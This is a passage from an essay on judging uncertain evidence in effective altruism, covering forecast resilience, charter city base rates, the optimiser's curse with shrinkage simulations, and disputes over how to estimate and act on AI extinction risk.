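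Lewis later advised people not to round off their uncertain judgements, or use words like "unlikely", to avoid sounding too sure. If someone's best guess at the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year is 12%, rounding it to 10% discards information and puts an error of a sixth into any calculation that uses it. He cited forecasting research in which rounding probabilities to one of seven values made even mediocre forecasters less accurate.

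He proposes instead to state the 12% with its resilience, meaning how little the estimate is likely to move after more thought or evidence. The forecaster might add that five more hours of work would probably shift it by 6 points. Readers can then tell a quick guess from a careful one, and a funder can see which guesses deserve more research.

Numbers also make it possible to check forecasts later. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed past long-range forecasts and found that they were often too imprecise to assess for accuracy.

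Saying how resilient a judgement is does not make it more accurate. The stated resilience is also a judgement, and an overconfident forecaster will probably overstate it. Two people can also hold very different estimates and agree that neither is resilient. They then know why they disagree but still have to decide what to do.

Another problem is that a guess can look resilient simply because little further evidence can be obtained. In the example above, the sceptic's initial guess is typically about 0.2 from the truth, but the sceptic should expect a trial in 20 regions to move it by only about 0.08. If no larger trial is possible, the guess will look resilient despite its likely error. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by also giving a range for the true effect. Lewis recommends such ranges, though he thinks they work best when people expect to learn the true value eventually, and people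 often never learn the true effect of a social policy.

### Charter cities and the choice of comparison

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. The choice of reference class was central to a dispute in 2021, after Schukraft and Bernard assessed charter cities for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. A charter city is a new city, built on mostly empty land, that the host country allows to write many of its own laws. The economist Paul Romer developed the idea from 2008, and its supporters hope that these cities will grow fast enough to lift many people out of poverty.

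Supporters also suggest that charter cities could serve as laboratories for new forms of government. Schukraft and Bernard expect charter cities to be few, expensive and different from one another, so researchers would struggle to draw robust lessons from them. Using Lewis's phrase, they write that the case for the laboratories is weaker if we expect reality "to be underpowered".

The same shortage of cases affects their own estimate of how fast the cities would grow. Since no true charter city existed yet, they turned to special economic zones, areas where governments offer businesses better infrastructure, lighter rules or lower taxes. A World Bank study had measured the growth of 346 zones from satellite images of their night lights. The median zone grew slightly more slowly than its country, and only 65 outgrew theirs by a clear margin.

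Schukraft and Bernard therefore assumed that the median charter city would grow no faster than its country, with a long tail of better outcomes. Over 50 years, their model gave an expected return of 127 times the money spent on advocacy and advice. They wanted a return of about 1,000 times, which they attributed to the best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. They gave charter cities a 5% chance of exceeding that, and warned readers not to take the model literally. In the comments on the Rethink Priorities post, they called the effect on growth the key parameter and said it was "very uncertain".

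Mark Lutter, who founded the Charter Cities Institute, replied there that these zones were the wrong comparison. Most are small, serve a single industry and have little power over their own rules. He thought Shenzhen was much closer to a charter city, because it covered more than 320 square kilometres in 1980 and the provincial government had wide authority over it.

In the Charter Cities Institute newsletter, Lutter added that China had grown by about 10% a year for three decades, and Shenzhen by 26% a year from 1980 to 2008. He did not expect other countries to match this. But he gave a 20% chance of a charter city growing about 6 percentage points faster than its country, and a 5% chance of it growing more than 10 points faster.

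The answer depends heavily on how fast a charter city grows compared with its country. If it only keeps pace, as the typical zone roughly does, its residents gain nothing relative to everyone else. In Lutter's example, the country grows at 2% a year and the city at 8%. If they start with equal average incomes, the city's will be about three times the country's after 20 years.

Schukraft and Bernard saw a tension in crediting special economic zones with China's growth while rejecting them as a comparison. They also worried that relying on Shenzhen alone was cherry-picking. The second point is strong, because people cite Shenzhen for its success, so a base rate taken from it leaves out the failures.

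But the World Bank study covered only zones of up to 10 square kilometres, the smallest size Lutter's institute suggests for a charter city, so it lacks the evidence he most needs, on larger zones. Within that range the larger zones did better, which is some reason to expect more from a whole city. A forecaster of the kind Lewis admires might start from how ordinary zones performed, adjust upwards for size and autonomy, and give Shenzhen a little weight.

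The two sides may also disagree more about exceptional cities than typical ones. Lutter accepts that some charter cities will fail, and his probabilities are compatible with a median city that grows no faster than its country. Even if every city outside his two optimistic scenarios gained nothing, the average growth advantage would still be roughly 1.5 percentage points a year. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how often rare successes occur, and a few hundred small zones provide little evidence about that.

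Schukraft and Bernard wanted somebody to study the zones most like charter cities. Such a study could narrow the disagreement, but researchers would first have to decide which features make a zone similar enough to include. If they require a large area, real autonomy and a mix of industries, the remaining zones will match charter cities better, but there will be far fewer of them.

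## Choosing between causes when the evidence is unequal, and the case of AI risk

Donors who compare causes often find good trials for one and almost none for another. Lewis left his readers to work out how to choose between such causes and how to apply his argument to the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

The argument fits AI risk because very capable AI will arrive only once, so nobody can compare worlds that adopted a safety policy with worlds that did not. Researchers can collect plenty of data on narrower questions about AI systems. If they run a model through the same test 10,000 times and it misbehaves in 5% of the runs, the margin of error is less than half a percentage point. But all those runs come from one model, so they are much weaker evidence about how a more capable model will behave in real use, just as a survey of thousands of people in one country is much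 weaker evidence about people in another.

### Economic growth and trial-tested charity

The same choice arises in global development. In *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020), Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued that EA paid too much attention to programmes that trials can test. "Randomista" development favours interventions that researchers can assign at random to people or villages, such as bed nets, deworming pills and cash grants. Hillebrandt and Halstead thought research and advocacy to speed up growth in poor countries could do more good, because growth in countries such as China has raised incomes on a far larger scale than any such programme.

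Suppose a reform would raise the incomes of 100 million people by $100 a year for ten years, a gain of $100 billion. A campaign costing $10 million raises the chance of reform from 10% to 11%. The expected gain is $1 billion, or 100 times the cost. But a trial with 80% power to detect that one-percentage-point increase would require nearly 30,000 countries.

Lewis's argument explains why the evidence for even an excellent campaign of this kind would be weak. But it gives donors no reason to believe the 1-point figure, and if the true figure is a hundredth of that, the campaign only breaks even. Donors who rely only on trials avoid this kind of error but may miss the largest gains.

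### The 2026 dispute over evidence for AI risk

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a Forum post from 2026, applies a strict standard of evidence to AI risk. Its author, who has reviewed papers for computer science conferences, uses "evidence" in the same sense as evidence-based policy. Under this standard, results need not be peer-reviewed before publication, but they should withstand wide scrutiny and replication.

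The author thinks that predictions of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, don't meet this standard. Many rely on stories, such as the scenario *AI 2027* or the parables in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others rely on models built specifically to make the prediction. The author compares these models to city politicians' forecasts for a new railway, in which supporters and opponents each adjust the assumptions until they get the numbers they want. The author also objects to "evidence mismatch", or using evidence for one claim to support another.

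The author considers existential risk from AI an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He supports research on AI and some regulation, and would include AI in general preparations for emergencies, as Finland does with digital threats. But he thinks charitable money should go to causes with proven benefits.

The post's main critic in the comments agreed that people who expect AGI soon often overrate their methods, but objected to ignoring their evidence. The critic argued that keeping the status quo is also a decision and can have serious consequences. Lewis answered that donors can fund a different cause that has good evidence, so they are not choosing between AI and doing nothing.

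The critic replied that having better evidence for one cause does not show that the cause does more good. If one stock will probably return 1–2% and another 0–10%, the first is safer, but the second may well have the higher expected return. The critic accepted that donors should shrink uncertain estimates, perhaps heavily, and said that either cause could then look better.

The author feared that without a minimum standard of evidence, people could justify any project by combining a weak argument with high stakes, and pointed out that creationists also cite "evidence". The critic answered that there is a large middle ground between pseudoscience and well-replicated studies.

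The critic has the stronger argument, because a minimum standard treats a study just below it as worthless and a study just above it as sound. A discount that grows with uncertainty avoids this abrupt change and still protects donors from most weak arguments. *Don't accuse your interlocutor of making arguments that aren’t rooted in evidence* (TFD, 2026) also gives a practical reason to drop the accusation. It starts a quarrel about what counts as evidence, when the accuser usually means that the evidence does not support the conclusion. Much of the Forum thread became a quarrel of this kind.

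The author's fear is still reasonable. Reflective Altruism's *The nontrivial probability gambit* describes how some defenders of work on the far future answer critics who call a claim implausible or poorly supported. They reply that the claim deserves at least a "nontrivial" probability, and that this is enough when the stakes are so high. But a 1% chance is a thousand times larger than a 0.001% chance, so anyone who asserts the 1% without argument has assumed most of what they needed to show.

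Part of the post is now out of date. Its example of evidence mismatch was a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The author wrote that progress on the benchmark was no evidence of progress in other domains, or even in real-world programming. Since then, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) has described how one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another language in 11 days.

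Progress on coding benchmarks has therefore carried over to at least some real programming. That progress doesn't show whether such systems will escape human control, and the author's demand for evidence on that question is still reasonable.

### Why the best-looking cause disappoints

The critic's proposal to shrink uncertain estimates corrects a bias that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse in 2006. People who rank options by estimated value and choose the top one tend to choose an option they have overestimated. The Forum's entry on the *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

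In *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026), the blogger titotal simulated what happens when some estimates are noisier than others. The model has 30 programmes whose true effects average zero lives saved, with a standard deviation of 100. Half are "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and half are "speculative", with errors of 200. The programme with the highest estimate is speculative 93% of the time, and it is usually the wrong choice.

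This is because, on average, the best-looking speculative programme appears to save about 388 lives but actually saves 78, while the best-looking grounded programme appears to save 194 and actually saves 155.

To correct for this, a donor multiplies each estimate by a shrinkage factor. Let τ be the standard deviation of true effects, which is the width of the prior, and s the standard deviation of the error. If the prior is centred on zero:

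shrinkage factor = τ² / (τ² + s²)

This gives 0.8 for the grounded programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative programme needs an estimate four times as high to match a grounded one. With the correction, the simulation chose a grounded programme about 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two types about 75% of the time.

A commenter in the 2026 dispute suggested a rule of thumb based on Smith and Winkler's work: if one cause is ten times less certain than another, its estimate should be discounted a hundredfold. The table shows how well this rule works for errors of 1 and 10.

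| Width of the prior (τ) | Share kept when the error is 1 | Share kept when the error is 10 | Relative discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.01% | about 99 |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | about 50 |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | about 2 |

The rule's hundredfold discount is nearly right when the prior is very narrow, but then even the more certain estimate shrinks by 99%. With a wide prior, the right discount is only twofold. A hundredfold discount is therefore the upper limit, and a donor who always applies it will often give uncertain causes too little weight.

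The table also assumes that both causes have the same prior. As titotal points out, how much to shrink an estimate depends on the ratio of its error to the spread of true effects. If estimates for work on AI risk have errors ten times as large as those for global health, but the true effects also vary ten times as much, both estimates should be shrunk by the same factor. People believe something like this if they think that preventing a catastrophe could do far more good than any health programme, but that much of the work on AI risk achieves nothing.

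### Applying the curse to estimates of extinction

A second simulation shows how much the prior can matter. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, titotal (2026) imagines a researcher who ranks 100 threats by their estimated chance of ending humanity. The true chances start at 1 in 10 million, and threats with ten times the chance are a tenth as common. The researcher's estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth about 68% of the time. The top-ranked threat typically appears to have about a 1% chance of ending humanity, but its true chance is closer to 1 in a million. The median overestimate is about 60,000-fold.

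Ranking only 10 threats reduces the overestimate to about 1,000-fold. In another version, half the threats are grounded, with errors of a factor of 10, and half are speculative, with errors of a factor of 100. The top speculative threat then looks 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, although the grounded one is actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal compares this with Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war.

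Several Forum readers attributed the result to the model's assumptions. dan.pandori thought the model made the true risks too similar and the errors too large. A rerun with more varied risks and smaller errors still gave a median overestimate of more than 100-fold. Jack_S objected that the model assumes there are no high-probability threats and doesn't let researchers learn from new evidence.

Jack_S's first point can be checked against the model's starting assumptions, which imply only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. Someone who accepts those assumptions should distrust an estimate of 10% for AI, but someone who thinks a new technology could plausibly be that dangerous has a different prior and will shrink the estimate much less. The simulation is a good warning about rankings of speculative threats, but it cannot establish which prior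 is right. titotal grants that there is no easy way to validate the model, and adds that a threat can be worth preventing even if it could not kill everyone.

### Where the prior comes from

Coverage Critic, a former GiveWell analyst, had raised this problem in 2019 in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. Coverage Critic accepts that Smith and Winkler's correction may work well for an organisation with long records of what it expected from projects and what they achieved. Effective altruists rarely have such records, because nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most charitable programmes and many of the causes are new.

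The analyst calls the correction a "wrong-way reduction" because it replaces a hard problem with a simple method that needs something people do not have. To show how imprecise the substitutes can be, the analyst estimates the chance that somebody will emulate a whole human brain on a computer within the analyst's lifetime, starting at 1 in 10,000, moving to 1 in 100 on second thoughts, and compromising on 1 in 1,000. Calling such a number a prior does not make it informative. The analyst suggests instead assessing each opportunity with several different models and funding work whose results people can observe.

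One reply is that donors who refuse to choose a prior still treat the evidence as if they had one. Taking every estimate at face value amounts to using an infinitely wide prior, and ignoring every cause that lacks good studies has the same effect as a prior with no width, centred on zero. Both are hard to defend, so a rough prior in between may be better. But the analyst is right that the result will be only as good as the guess, so donors should check whether a different prior would change their choice.

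GiveWell already makes one adjustment of this kind. It multiplies its estimate of how much deworming raises incomes by 0.13, because the estimate depends mostly on follow-ups to a single experiment. That factor is right if the prior is centred on zero and the error is about 2.6 times as large as the spread of true effects. A donor to AI safety doesn't have even one experiment that measures how much a grant reduces the risk of extinction.

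Even perfect data on effects would not settle the choice between causes, because donors must also decide how to value what each cause achieves. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, points out that comparing malaria with pandemics involves disputed questions about future people, and comparing people with chickens involves similar disputes about animals. He thinks the philosophical evidence on such questions is weaker than the evidence from a single randomised trial in social science, which effective altruists would already distrust.

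Davis tested how much the answer depends on the method for combining moral views. He entered one set of probabilities for different ethical theories into Rethink Priorities' "moral parliament" tool and ran it with several methods. Depending on the method, at least 75% of the money could go to any one of global health, animal welfare or reducing global catastrophic risks. Under one voting method, adding a tenth project to a list of nine changed the allocation substantially.

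Some people respond to weak arguments by falling back on their priors. Davis accepts this if they mean the probabilities they hold after weighing the evidence. If they mean an unexamined intuition or a favourite theory, he thinks relying on that is even worse than trusting a weak philosophical argument. He thinks intuitions should be a last resort, and that people who use them should say so.

This limits Lewis's defence of judgement. Forecasters can learn from feedback on their predictions, but nobody gets feedback on how much weight future people deserve. Davis concludes that donors should not be confident that any one cause is best, and he leans towards spreading money between causes. He still thinks they can rule out a charity if another does the same job for less money.

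### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem under time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, calls it the "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that waiting for perfect evidence is not always possible, but acting on too little is also risky. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, while delay may leave society unprepared if AI advances suddenly. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* calls it alarming that an expert panel would even consider acting on limited evidence.

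The case for waiting depends on whether the evidence will arrive before the harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will do 50 units of damage unless the government takes a precaution that costs 1 unit and fully prevents it. Acting now costs 1, and never acting costs 2.5 on average. The government could also wait a year, learn whether the danger is real, and act only if it is. If a real danger has a 10% chance of striking during that year, waiting costs about 0.3 on average and is the best choice. If the chance is 50%, waiting costs about 1.3, and acting now is better.

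This calculation assumes that a year of waiting would settle the question. Lewis's argument suggests that for single events it often won't, in which case delay increases the danger without providing evidence. Governments can improve their position by adopting measures that produce evidence. For example, the critic in the Forum dispute proposed requiring outside audits of companies that use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. The audits could reveal how current models behave and would be useful even if the larger fears proved wrong.

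### What forecasts can settle

The Forecasting Research Institute has investigated why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. In its 2022 tournament, months of discussion changed few minds. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The institute's 2025 check of near-term accuracy matters because nobody can wait until 2100 to see who was right. If the more worried group had been more accurate, that would have been a reason to trust it about the long run. But the two groups did about equally well, and the comparison had little statistical power. With 38 independent questions, it could reliably detect a difference only if the average gap in accuracy was at least 0.45 times the typical variation in that gap from question to question.

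Both groups had expected slower progress in AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong, but this is only one question, and it concerns what AI can do rather than whether it is dangerous.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) surveyed a panel in April and May on when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Since the superforecasters expected the milestone slightly sooner, a lower estimate of the danger need not come from expecting slower progress.

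Others expect important milestones much sooner, and those forecasts will be easier to check. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, predicts when a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier and expressed more confidence in them, citing better models and evidence. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) lists the difference between tidy tasks and messy real work among the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers are studying this difference by letting AI manage a real café and shop, and they can repeat these experiments as models improve.

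Forecasts of extinction will never get a useful test of this kind. Suppose someone today thinks the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2100, that person should raise the probability that the lower figure is right from 50% to only 50.7%. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.
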